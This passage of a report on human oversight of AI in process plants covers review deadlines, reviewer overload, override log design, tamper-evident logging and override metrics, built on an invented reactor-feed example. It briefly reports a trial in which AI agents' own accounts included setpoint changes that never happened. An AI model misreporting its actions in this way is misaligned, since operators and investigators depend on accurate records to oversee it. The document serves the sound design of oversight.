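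The rule against letting the task supervisor decide also suits AI. A supervisor whose production target depends on the extra feed should not be the one to release it. It also makes sense to give the decision to one person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. For challenges, the written procedure can name a position, such as the shift manager, but the operator's screen should show the name and phone number of the person holding it that night.

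The analogy is weaker on independence. The holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for operations as well as safety, so the rule gives the decision to someone with authority and local knowledge but not to someone independent of production. The holder can also often inspect the job, which is physical and already stopped, whereas a reviewer may have to judge a forecast about something nobody can see.

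Under Chevron's bypass rules, some people sign for a bypass and stand in for the missing protection, authorised staff hold the keys and codes, and the local operating authority sets how often staff must inspect the bypass. The work of a challenge can be divided in a similar way. The reviewer decides, the control room operator carries out the decision, a technician checks the equipment, and a more senior manager sets the rules on how long a hold may last. The reviewer can then concentrate on one question without also running the plant.

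### Independence or local knowledge

At night these criteria can conflict. The shift manager on site knows that this level sensor stuck last winter and can talk to the technician in person, but is also responsible for the night's production. An engineer on call at home has no production target, but sees only the data someone sends and may need ten minutes to wake up and log in.

A reasonable compromise is to require a second person's agreement only when the reviewer chooses the less cautious option. The shift manager alone could uphold a challenge to the feed increase, because that decision goes against the manager's own interest in production. Releasing the increase over the operator's objection would also need the agreement of the engineer on call. The engineer could block a release but not order one, so the shift manager would remain the reviewer. With a protective output, upholding the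 challenge is the less cautious option, so suspending a gas alarm would need the second person's agreement. No published trial has tested this arrangement, and one drawback is that a sound proposal would stay on hold until the deadline if the engineer didn't answer the phone.

If Aker BP's control room in Stavanger is running a platform with nobody aboard, there is no local knowledge to lose. A reviewer in another building can see the same trends as the control room operator, so the site may as well choose the most independent reviewer. Once a maintenance crew lands, one of its members should be able to keep any AI output that affects the crew on hold, even if the onshore reviewer disagrees. The US regulator's requirement for a holder aboard whenever a crew is working supports this.

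### How long the reviewer has

A deadline based on office habits, such as one hour for every challenge, would be too long for some hazards and needlessly short for others. The plant sets the real limit:

*Time to decide = time until a limit is reached − time needed to act − margin*

During the hold, the tank upstream of the reactor gains 8 tonnes an hour from 02:15. If it has room for only 11.6 tonnes, not the 24 assumed earlier, it will be full at 03:42, 90 minutes after the challenge. Bringing the upstream unit back down takes 20 minutes and the site wants a 25-minute margin, which leaves 45 minutes to decide.

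| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:12 | The operator challenges the increase, and the hold starts |
| 02:15 | The upstream unit goes up to 108, and the tank starts to fill |
| 02:42 | If nobody has decided, the challenge passes to the on-call manager |
| 02:57 | Deadline: if nobody has decided, the expiry rule applies |
| 03:17 | If the cut in inflow started at 02:57, it is now complete |
| 03:42 | Without a cut, the tank is full |

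With the original 24 tonnes of room, the same formula gives a deadline of 04:30.

Fuel tank owners already make similar calculations to prevent ordinary overfilling, though not for AI, under the American Petroleum Institute's standard API 2350. The owner starts from the highest level the liquid can reach without causing harm, then calculates the other critical levels, alarm positions and response times for each tank, according to Processing Magazine's *Tank Overfill 'Levels of Concern' and Recommended Actions*. Process Worldwide's *Reducing the Risk of Overfills* says the response time has to cover detecting the problem, triggering an alarm and stopping the flow. The default minimum is 45 minutes for one category of tank and 30 for another, though owners may calculate and document their own, according to APG Sensors' *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*. The 20 minutes of action and 25 of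 margin in the example add up to 45 only by coincidence.

Under API 2350, sites guarantee the response time by setting the alarm low enough. A challenge can come at any moment, so the site can control the time available only by limiting how full the tank gets. In the example, each extra tonne of free capacity gives the reviewer another seven and a half minutes.

The margin allows for uncertainty in the formula's inputs. If the cut in inflow starts at 02:57 and has no effect until 03:17, the tank will have gained 8.3 tonnes by then, leaving room for 3.3 more. But the tank gains the difference between two large flows, so a small error in either has a large effect. If the upstream unit were producing 112 tonnes an hour instead of 108, less than 4% over plan, the tank would gain 12 tonnes an hour and overflow at 03:13, before the cut took effect. The software should therefore recalculate the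 deadline from the tank's actual level every few minutes. It can make the deadline earlier automatically, but only the reviewer or the on-call manager should be able to make it later, and only on the basis of a new measurement.

None of the inputs to the deadline calculation should come from the instrument in dispute. Here the operator doubts the reactor's level sensor, which the calculation doesn't use. If the operator doubted the upstream tank's gauge instead, the site would have to assume the least free space the tank could plausibly have. Where several limits are approaching, the one that would be reached first sets the deadline.

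Sometimes the formula leaves no time for review. If the tank had been 40 minutes from full at 02:12, the deadline would have passed five minutes earlier, and the operator should start cutting the inflow immediately and let the review follow. A partial step can also give the reviewer more time. If the operator had asked the upstream unit at 02:12 to settle at 104 tonnes an hour, and the change had taken effect 20 minutes later, the tank would have filled at half the rate from 02:32 and the deadline would have moved to 04:07. Gaining those 70 minutes may well justify losing 4 tonnes an hour if the technician is on the far side of the site.

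In the example, the reviewer sends a technician to the reactor as soon as the alert arrives. At 02:38 the technician reports by radio that the sensor is stuck. At 02:40 the reviewer upholds the challenge, cancels the increase and holds any further proposals based on that reading until someone repairs the sensor. The reviewer also has to tell the upstream unit to come back down to 100, because upholding the challenge does not stop the tank from filling. The unit is back at 100 by 03:00, with room for 5.6 tonnes left in the tank.

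### When nobody decides in time

If the reviewer had not decided by 02:42, the on-call manager would have had 15 minutes. That is enough only if the manager can start thinking about the problem within a minute or two, so an early warning at 02:27 would help. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, describes an escalation pathway as having triggers, named parties and response times. The trigger here should be automatic, because a tired reviewer who still hopes to settle the matter is a poor judge of when to hand it over.

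If the manager doesn't decide either, the expiry rule takes effect at 02:57. There are three basic rules.

| If the deadline passes | When it is defensible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the output | The plant stays safe without it | The plant loses a sound improvement |
| Let it proceed | It protects someone, or a wrong one would do little harm | Silence becomes approval |
| Go to the fallback | Waiting is itself becoming dangerous | The fallback may fail or cause an upset |

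Cancelling works for most proposals to increase production, since the optimiser can repeat them in the morning. If the site cancels the feed increase, it also has to slow the upstream unit, because the tank is filling.

Letting an output proceed when nobody decides is easiest to defend for protective outputs, which stay in force during the review anyway. It can also suit a work order. If an AI system orders a relief valve inspection and the maintenance planner challenges it as a duplicate, letting the order proceed may waste a crew's afternoon on a second inspection. The same rule would be a mistake for the feed increase, because a reviewer who wanted the extra production could get it by not answering the phone, and no record would show that anyone had approved it.

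In the invented figures used earlier, half an hour's delay costs $500 and overfilling the reactor costs $50,000. Cancelling the increase at 02:57 until the day shift arrives at 06:00 costs about $3,000. Letting it proceed costs $5,000 on average if one challenge in ten is right, but $2,500 if only one in twenty is. These averages leave out the danger to anyone standing near the reactor, which is reason enough to cancel. But a site that often loses $3,000 to an expired challenge should pay for better night cover instead of loosening the rule.

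Engineers should choose the expiry rule for each type of output in advance. If reviewers could choose it when the output needs review, they would have another way to decide without taking responsibility. Every expiry should also count as a failure of the procedure, even if nothing went wrong, because two people had a chance to decide and neither did.

### Holds that last for days

The review took 28 minutes, but the hold on later proposals may last for days if a replacement sensor has to come from abroad. Chevron's bypass standard sets two time limits that help with such holds.

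The first is the 30-minute exemption for sensor testing and maintenance. Full authorisation for a ten-minute test would take longer than the test, and constant contact between the field and the control room partly compensates for the steps the crew skips. By analogy, a challenge needs only the software's automatic entries if the reviewer settles it within half an hour, stays in touch with the operator, and has no other challenge open on the unit. A longer hold needs the same formalities as a longer bypass.

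The second is the 72-hour limit on a bypass without a formal review. The clock does not restart when a bypass ends and a new one begins, because a crew could then avoid the review indefinitely by briefly ending the bypass every third day. If the challenge came on a Monday, the clock on the optimiser's proposals should therefore run out at 02:12 on Thursday, even if someone released them briefly on Tuesday and the operator challenged them again that night. At that point engineers should ask whether the optimiser ought to depend on a single level sensor. Chevron also requires staff to record active bypasses in a register in the main control centre and to document regular inspections of them. Long-running holds should be recorded and inspected in the same way, because a hold that everyone is used to is easy to forget.

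Seventy-two hours covers six 12-hour shifts, so the reviewer will change several times. Permits to work have the same problem. ConocoPhillips' *Permit to Work Supplemental Requirements* gives operators two options at the daily change of operator. The outgoing and incoming operators can review the job together, and then the incoming operator signs the permit and takes over responsibility. Or they can close the permit until the incoming operator inspects the area and either revalidates the permit or issues a new one.

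Joint review would work in much the same way for AI holds. The second option needs some care, because closing a permit stops the work, whereas closing a hold would let the AI output take effect. Instead, any permission the previous reviewer gave should lapse. If the night reviewer had temporarily allowed a feed of 104 tonnes an hour, the feed would return to 100 at the shift change unless the day reviewer renewed the permission. Under this rule, the safer state takes effect if nobody acts.

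### How one reviewer becomes overloaded

A simple queueing model shows what happens when the reviewer has more than one challenge to deal with. It assumes that challenges arrive at random at a steady average rate, that one reviewer takes them in order and does nothing else, and that nobody withdraws a challenge. Reviews are assumed to take 12 minutes on average, with many short ones and a few long ones. Both the gaps between arrivals and the review times follow exponential distributions.

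A reviewer working at that pace can finish five challenges an hour. If n challenges arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision is then 1/(5 − n) hours. That is 20 minutes when two challenges arrive each hour and one hour when four do.

| Challenges an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Share that miss a 45-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
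| 1 | 20% | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 20 minutes | 11% |
| 3 | 60% | 30 minutes | 22% |
| 4 | 80% | 60 minutes | 47% |

At four challenges an hour, the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, but a challenge that arrives during a long review still has to wait, and the queue takes a long time to clear. A manager looking at the staffing figures might mistake the idle time for spare capacity. At five an hour, the queue would never settle to a steady length.

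The averages depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the averages would be 16 minutes at two challenges an hour and 36 at four. Real reviews probably fall between that case and the one assumed earlier. The assumption that challenges arrive at random is more doubtful, and it makes the averages too low. One failed sensor can upset several AI outputs at once, so ten challenges may arrive in five minutes after a quiet night. Merging challenges with the same cause helps, and so does taking the one with the nearest deadline first instead of the oldest.

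At four challenges an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to resolve a challenge from 60 minutes to about 14. Each challenge would still have one named reviewer, whichever of the two picked it up. Few plants would pay for two reviewers at night, but the on-call manager could serve as the second whenever the software forecast that a new challenge would miss its deadline.

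### When review becomes a formality

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by hurrying. In the same model, with four challenges an hour, cutting the average review from 12 minutes to six reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 10. Those times would look excellent, but the reviewer would probably release the increase before the technician reached the reactor.

Kasneci and Kasneci describe "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews AI outputs but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The person may have too little time, expertise, evidence or authority, or no incentive to object. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. They report repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers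 are overloaded or the output reads fluently. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, which is a practical reason to keep reviewers independent of production. Automation bias would also push reviewers towards quick acceptance.

The charge is plausible, but the evidence behind it is thin. Kasneci and Kasneci present a perspective with no new data. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of the 122 studies they reviewed as high quality and found that researchers had evaluated human oversight mostly in simulated conditions. Their main examples come from medicine, lending and public administration, where a reviewer can rarely send a technician to check the AI's output by measurement. Industrial reviewers can do this if the deadline leaves enough time.

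Formal review can also harm the reviewer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily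 to human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that the design hid the information they needed and that managers had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks.

The accident weakens the case for giving humans the last word, since the operators overrode a protection that was working. It supports the rule that protective outputs stay in force during a review. It also shows the limits of adding a reviewer, because a second person looking at the same full tank would probably have agreed with the first. The operators lacked a direct reading, which another reviewer could not have supplied.

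Naming a reviewer could create a crumple zone. If the feed increase goes ahead and the reactor overfills, the release will carry one name, and investigators will be tempted to stop there. Leaving the reviewer anonymous would be worse, because nobody would have a clear duty to decide. The written procedure should instead limit the reviewer's responsibility before anything goes wrong. Reviewers should answer for what they did with the evidence and time they had, and the company should answer for the choice of optimiser, the single level sensor, night-shift staffing and the length of the deadline.

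Most of the proposed remedies are practical. Kasneci and Kasneci want a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, access to primary evidence, measurable escalation routes, a named person responsible for the system's safety from end to end, and fixed failure thresholds at which the organisation withdraws the system. They also suggest that people justify important decisions in their own words. At 02:40 that could be as short as "Technician confirms level sensor stuck", which is hard to write without having spoken to the technician. A minimum review time is harder to apply. A 12-minute minimum would prevent hasty approvals, but it would also delay obvious ones and lengthen the queue, so a site that sets one has to staff for it.

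Measuring whether reviewers actually check the outputs is harder. A reviewer who releases 95% of challenged outputs may be approving them without checking, or the AI system may usually be right. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point about high approval rates in general, and suggest tracking the average review time and planting errors to see how many reviewers catch. In a running plant, a planted error could distract the reviewer from a real one, so the site should use past cases or a training simulator. It would also need many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

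Some sites will have nobody suitable on a night shift. At those sites, the optimiser should go back to giving advice when the day staff leave, so that only operators make changes. The Straits Times column argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence, and naming a reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority for the job would create that illusion.

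## What the override log records

The reviewer cancelled the feed increase at 02:40, but the hold on later proposals will stay in place after the shift ends. At 06:00 a new operator will take over with a level reading that is still wrong and an outlet valve that is still in manual. The new operator needs to know what is on hold, what is running the plant in the meantime and what happens next.

Other people will need the same record later. If the reactor had overfilled, investigators would want to know what the operator saw at 02:12 and how long the reviewer had to decide. An engineer reviewing the optimiser at the end of the year would want to know how often it had relied on bad readings. The override log is therefore used to run the current shift, reconstruct events and find patterns. The new operator wants a few facts on one screen, investigators want everything in the order it happened,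 and engineers want consistently worded entries they can count. One set of records can serve all of them if the software gives each a different view.

### Which fields the log needs

| Field | Mainly for | Nearest item in Chevron's bypass rules |
|---|---|---|
| The output and when it is due | Everyone | The protection on bypass |
| AI system and version | Engineers | None |
| Inputs and confidence as shown at the time | Investigators | None |
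| Who objected and why | Reviewer, engineers | Hazard assessment |
| Start and end of the hold | Current shift | Authorised period |
| Fallback | Current shift | Additional safeguards |
| Reviewer and deadline | Current shift | Authorised staff and the 72-hour limit |
| Decision and reasons | Investigators | Authorising signatures |
| Later outcome | Engineers | Check on return to service |

Chevron requires a register of active bypasses but doesn't list its columns or say which are required. Most of the items in the table come from the permit and the other paperwork around the register. Anyone in the control room must be able to consult the register, and that rule suits active holds too. The bypass rules don't need to require a model version or inputs because an isolated relief valve does nothing until someone reconnects it, whereas an optimiser keeps producing new outputs.

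European standards bodies are drafting a rule for AI logs that would apply in any sector. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent the draft, *prEN 18229-1*, to its members for comment in May 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed it as open for public consultation until 20 August, and the standard's provisional publication date is May 2027. AI systems would have to record events automatically, partly so that the companies using them can monitor how they operate. CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to check that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. An override log also has to record why the operator disagreed, because the optimiser at 02:10 may have worked exactly as approved.

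The European draft refers to an international one, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), for technical detail. In that draft, a log entry can contain a time, a source, an event code, data and a severity level. One of the example codes is "user override event", and people may enter overrides by hand. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps among the information to log. These items describe how a system handles errors, so a site would have to extend them to cover challenges, because a challenged output may not involve a software error. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither draft was final.

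DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a companion draft on human oversight, has separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state. A log with a single event code for all four would mix up different decisions. Challenges would need another code.

No ready-made format covers all the fields in the table. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the AI system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. This list omits the objection, the hold, the reviewer and the outcome. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares existing formats for logging automated decisions and finds none that combines a decision's context and logic with a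 record of human overrides.

### An identity for the AI system

If the optimiser raised the feed through the operator's login, the control system would record the change as the operator's, and anyone relying on the log after an accident would blame the wrong party. A shared account for all automatic control would be little better, because the optimiser's changes would look the same as the level loop's.

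Investigators can recalculate what a conventional level loop did from its reading, target and tuning, but they may not be able to do this for the optimiser. CISA and its partner agencies note that engineers usually build randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different responses. Other AI systems may behave differently after an update. The log therefore has to store both the output and the version of the system that produced it.

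Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, propose a project in which access systems would distinguish AI agents from people and logs would link each agent's actions to its own identity. They also ask how to connect those actions to the person who authorised them, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A plant would probably be better off with a fixed identity and a separate version number, because an engineer comparing this year's challenges with last year's needs to know that they concern the same optimiser. The project's suggested uses are office work, cyber-security and software development, so applying it to a reactor is an analogy.

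When a reviewer releases a proposal, the log entry needs to identify both the AI system that proposed the change and the person who allowed it. A production scheduler that proposes the same feed rate needs its own identity in the log. The software that passes commands to the plant should write these entries, because in Joo and Kim's trial the agents' own accounts included setpoint changes that had never happened.

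### The feed increase as a log entry

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) contains a sample record that a plant could adapt. In it, software choosing a fault label for a piece of equipment first scores a failed sensor at 0.91 and a failed damper linkage at 0.84. A human reviewer rejects one argument because a cited document excludes that unit's serial number, and adds that replacing the sensor had not cured the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, and the reviewer authorises the linkage label. The record numbers each step, names the person, the action and the reason, and points to a saved copy of the evidence, so a later reader can see what changed the result.

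The entry below does the same for the feed increase. The software version, level figures and confidence score are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Monday 02:10: raise reactor feed from 100 to 108 tonnes an hour at 02:15 |
| AI system | Feed optimiser, version 4.2 |
| Shown at the time | Level 62%, unchanged since 01:32; inflow and outflow both 100; confidence 94% |
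| Challenge | 02:12, control room operator. Code: instrument suspect. "Level flat for 40 minutes, sensor may be stuck." Feared harm: overfilling with no alarm |
| Could it still be stopped? | Yes, the feed had not changed |
| Hold | From 02:12, on any AI-generated feed increase and any proposal that uses the level reading |
| Fallback | Feed at 100; outlet valve in manual from 02:14, matched to the flow meters |
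| Reviewer and deadline | Shift manager, by 02:57; passes to the on-call manager at 02:42 |
| Expiry rule | Cancel the increase and slow the upstream unit |
| Evidence | 02:38, technician by radio: sensor stuck, gauge on the reactor shows 65% |
| Decision | 02:40, challenge upheld, increase cancelled. "Technician confirms level sensor stuck." Upstream unit told to return to 100 |
| Still open | Hold on proposals using the level reading; formal review due Thursday 02:12 |
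| Outcome | Added Wednesday 14:30: sensor replaced, new reading agrees with the gauge, day reviewer released the hold |

A conventional event list might reduce all this to the single line "02:12 operator override, feed 100." The new operator at 06:00 would not learn that the level reading was false or why the outlet valve was in manual, and might switch the valve back to automatic. The optimiser could propose the increase again at 06:05. If the sensor stuck again, nobody would connect the two events. The line would also be inaccurate, because it attributes the reviewer's decision to the operator.

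Investigators could recover some of the lost detail from the plant's stored measurements, such as the feed rate and the flat level trace. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a person overriding an AI saw, which confidence score and model version were involved, and whether intervention was possible. Royce Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct what the person saw, or whether the action was still reversible, unless the system captures it at the time. These are forum opinions about a clinician, but the point about timing applies equally well to a reactor. The software can easily fill in the "could it still be stopped?" field at 02:12, whereas by Wednesday people could only argue about the answer.

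When a reviewer changes an output, the log also needs to show whether they refined the decision or substituted a different one. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, records this with a flag, alongside the original output, the edit and the result. If the reviewer allows 104 tonnes an hour as a cautious first step towards the optimiser's 108, that is a refinement. Releasing the full 108 because of a technician's own reading is a new decision, even though the number matches the optimiser's.

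### Logging the outputs nobody challenged

The log has to include every output, whether or not anyone objected, because a log of objections alone can't show how common they are. Nine upheld challenges in a month would be alarming if the optimiser had made 30 proposals, but much less so if it had made 3,000.

The software can record most of these automatically, but it has to label them correctly. When a setpoint goes straight to the control loops, "took effect, no objection" is more accurate than "accepted", because perhaps nobody looked at it. When an operator receives advice and does nothing, the software can record only that it displayed the advice and no action followed. A one-click "seen, not following" button would distinguish some of the advice that operators chose not to follow from advice they missed, though it should stay optional for low-stakes advice.

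Expired holds are easy to leave out of the log because no one makes a decision when they expire. CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a missing decision at 02:57 counts. The entry should show whom the software alerted and when, and what the expiry rule did.

At Borouge International's crackers, 2,500 parameters a minute come to about 3.6 million readings a day, and copying them all into the override log would serve no purpose. The entry can hold the few values on the operator's screen and a reference to the rest in the plant's measurement archive. According to CEN's international draft, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow an AI system down. The draft allows more frequent recording when the situation warrants it, so a site could save the disputed readings every second during a hold and less often otherwise.

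CISA and its partner agencies also warn that a robust audit trail of AI decision-making may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one. Usually the hardest part to record is why the system made its choice. The log can store the explanation the optimiser displayed as evidence of what the operator read, but that explanation is not proof of how the optimiser reached its answer.

### Reason codes, free text and timing

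Reason codes make entries easier to count and search. An engineer can pull up every challenge marked "instrument suspect" in a few seconds, whereas reading a year of free text takes days. But when the list of codes is short, people tend to pick the nearest one or "other". The code "instrument suspect" alone would not have told the technician which instrument to check at 02:12, or what was odd about it.

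Singh and colleagues recommend one- or two-click reasons, because even ten seconds of structured input would be intolerable on a platform that gives clinicians dozens of recommendations an hour. At ten seconds each, a control room operator with 40 pieces of AI advice in a shift would spend less than seven minutes on input, which is bearable on a quiet night but not during an upset. One click should therefore be enough at first, with a written reason added later for high-stakes outputs. If a large share of entries are logged as "other", the site should revise the list of reasons. Singh and colleagues also want the system to record what the person did instead, since a rejection alone doesn't show which alternative was better.

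Waiting to write the reason can distort it. At 02:12 the operator wrote that the sensor "may be stuck". At 03:00, after the technician's call, the same person would probably have written that it was stuck, making a reasonable doubt look like certainty. Mototsugu Shiraki, in the forum thread that Phiri began, warns that people can easily rewrite a reason to fit the outcome if nobody recorded what they were trying to protect. The log should show both when something happened and when somebody typed the explanation. Nobody should be able to edit the first version, although anyone involved can add to it.

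For the same reason, all systems that write to the log should take their time from one source. If the optimiser's clock ran four minutes fast, the log would date its 02:10 proposal 02:14, and the operator's challenge at 02:12 would seem to have come before it.

### Protecting the log from changes

After an accident, people may want to change the log. For example, the supplier may want it to show a lower confidence score for the optimiser, and a reviewer may want it to show an earlier or later release. One common defence against tampering is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single character of the text produces a different code. Each new entry stores the code of the entry before it. If someone later changes 02:12 to 02:31 in the challenge entry, that entry's code changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Some of the formats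 that *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* compares already link their records this way.

A person who controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating every later code. To prevent this, the site can regularly send the latest code to someone outside that person's control, such as the regulator or the workers' safety representative. A forger would then have to alter that copy too. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, so sharing it is harmless.

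A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written. It would preserve an agent's false report of a setpoint change just as well as a true one. Booth and colleagues still list tamper-proof logging of what agents do and intend as an open question.

Corrections and outcomes have to be added as new entries linked to the old ones. For instance, Wednesday's note about the new sensor does not change Monday's text. The site also needs a rule for when the log fails. The international draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the AI system reacts if the log's memory overflows. In a plant, the optimiser should only give advice until logging resumes, but operators must still be able to override it, stop the work or take any other safety action.

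### How long to keep entries

Chevron keeps its bypass records for at least six months, or longer where the law or company policy requires, and *ComplianceAtlas* checks AI logs against the same six-month minimum under the EU AI Act. Six months would have covered the failures of the Buncefield gauge, which stuck 14 times in less than four months. That period might not cover the reactor's sensor, which the shift manager remembers sticking last winter. If the plant had deleted that entry, the crew would learn about the earlier fault only if the shift manager was on duty.

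Some harm takes much longer to appear. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft requires records to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A worker who breathes solvent while an AI gas alarm is suspended may fall ill years later. A sensible compromise is to delete the bulk measurements early and keep the entries about challenges, holds and suspended protections for much longer, perhaps for the life of the equipment. These entries take up little space but, unlike the measurements, they contain people's names.

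### Surveillance and blame

A log that records what an operator saw, how quickly they responded and whether they agreed with the machine is also a detailed record of that person's work. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic control systems that log every action by a controller, including voice communications with pilots and supervisors. A plant that copied this would have the technician's exact words at 02:38, but also every other conversation on that radio channel, and people who know they are being recorded may say less on it.

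The worry about blame is just as serious. If the operator had missed the flat trace, the log would show that it was on a named person's screen for 40 minutes. Workers who expect this may disregard outputs without recording it, choose the vaguest reason code or argue about the optimiser outside the system. The log would then lack the information it was kept to collect.

Each safeguard on the log data makes it harder to hold somebody to account. VDE's summary of the international draft mentions recording user identities only "where privacy permits", limiting who may read, write or delete entries, and not keeping logs indefinitely. The draft also covers de-identification, which removes the link between a record and the person it concerns.

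| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Roles instead of names in reports on patterns | Ranking operators | A reviewer who releases everything is harder to spot |
| Special permission to see names or hear recordings | Managers browsing for faults | Investigations start more slowly |
| Deletion after a fixed period | Old entries resurfacing in unrelated disputes | Evidence of slow harm disappears |
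| No use in appraisals | Punishment for challenging | A careless reviewer is harder to remove |

Replacing names with roles also gives operators weak anonymity on a small site. If only one control room operator works on Monday nights, anyone with the roster can work out who "control room operator, 02:12" was. Reports on patterns should therefore combine several months and shifts.

Recording more may be a better response to blame than recording less. An entry with only the operator's actions would invite the kind of verdict that followed Three Mile Island. The fuller entry also shows how long the reviewer had and that the optimiser, the control loop and the alarm shared one sensor. It could add how many other challenges were open and who had approved running with a single level sensor. Workers should be able to read the entries about themselves and attach a correction.

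How long a name should stay in the log also depends on whose it is. Someone who releases an output over an objection is exercising power over other people's safety, so the site should keep that name as long as it keeps the entry. The objector's name matters mainly while the case is open. After that, the site could replace it with a role, except where an investigation has begun. This would make it harder to prove that somebody had been raising false challenges for months, but a site more worried about too few challenges than too many can accept that.

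## What override records can and cannot show

After a year, the override log may hold several thousand AI outputs, and managers will want to know whether people are catching the optimiser's mistakes. Some things are easy to measure from the log, such as how long reviewers take, but it doesn't show how many wrong outputs nobody noticed, and those matter most for safety.

### The main measures

For this purpose, an output is wrong if acting on it would have left the plant less safe or worse off, given the true state of the equipment. Engineers can then calculate six measures.

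| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs people overrode ÷ all outputs | Good and bad overrides count the same |
| Share of challenges upheld | Challenges where the reviewer changed or cancelled the output ÷ challenges decided | High if people challenge only obvious errors |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that people stopped or corrected ÷ all wrong outputs | Needs a count of errors nobody noticed |
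| Time to decision | Time from the challenge to the reviewer's decision | Falls if reviewers hurry |
| Share expired | Challenges undecided at the deadline ÷ all challenges | Low if deadlines are too generous |
| Repeat challenges on one fault | Challenges after the first with the same cause | Low if people give up |

Some of these measures need to appear together, such as the average time to decision and the share of challenges that expire. If reviewers settle ten easy challenges in five minutes each and let ten hard ones expire, the average is five minutes, because the expired challenges have no decision time. The share expired would show that half the challenges were never decided.

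Override counts also depend on whether they include later reversals. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a study of medication warnings in a hospital, found that many doctors who cancelled an order after a warning later entered it again. The researchers therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A plant has the same problem if an operator accepts the optimiser's setpoint at 02:15 and changes it back at 02:40. The site should decide in advance how long it will look for such reversals.

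*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection procedure by the number of objections, since people may not know about the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. It also warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good.

### Two plants with the same override rate

Suppose two plants each receive 1,000 AI outputs in a year, of which 50 are wrong, and operators at each plant override 60.

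| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 30 | 5 |
| Sound outputs overridden | 30 | 55 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that took effect | 20 | 45 |

Plant B's operators are hardly better than chance at spotting wrong outputs. Someone who picked 60 outputs at random would catch three wrong ones on average, and five or more about one time in six.

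Plant A looks much better, but its operators also replaced 30 sound outputs. In total, Plant A ended up with 50 mistakes, the same number as if nobody had overridden anything, and Plant B ended up with 100. Mistakes in a plant rarely cost the same, though. At the invented costs used earlier, $50,000 for a wrong output that takes effect and $500 for a needless override, leaving the AI alone would cost $2.5 million. Plant A's mistakes cost about $1.0 million and Plant B's about $2.3 million, so even Plant B's poor overrides cost less than having none.

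The share of challenges upheld would not show how many errors operators missed. If operators at a third plant challenged only five outputs, all of them wrong, every challenge would be upheld, but they would still miss 45 errors.

### The missing comparison

Engineers can calculate the share of wrong outputs caught only if they know what each cancelled output would have done. Once the reviewer cancels the feed increase, nobody sees how the reactor would have run at 108 tonnes an hour. Statisticians call this unseen result a counterfactual. The technician's reading settles that case, but many cases have no such reading.

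*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy, in which people learn how good the machine's advice is only when they act. Someone who keeps declining to act gets no new evidence and may go on overruling good advice indefinitely. An operator who cancels every proposed feed increase is in the same position.

Protective outputs have the opposite problem, because obeying one hides whether it was necessary. If an AI system warns that a pump is about to fail and the crew replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed. In Herrmann's example, the operator keeps a spare ready and lets the pump run, and so finds out. A site can do that only when a failure would be harmless.

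### Ways to recover the comparison

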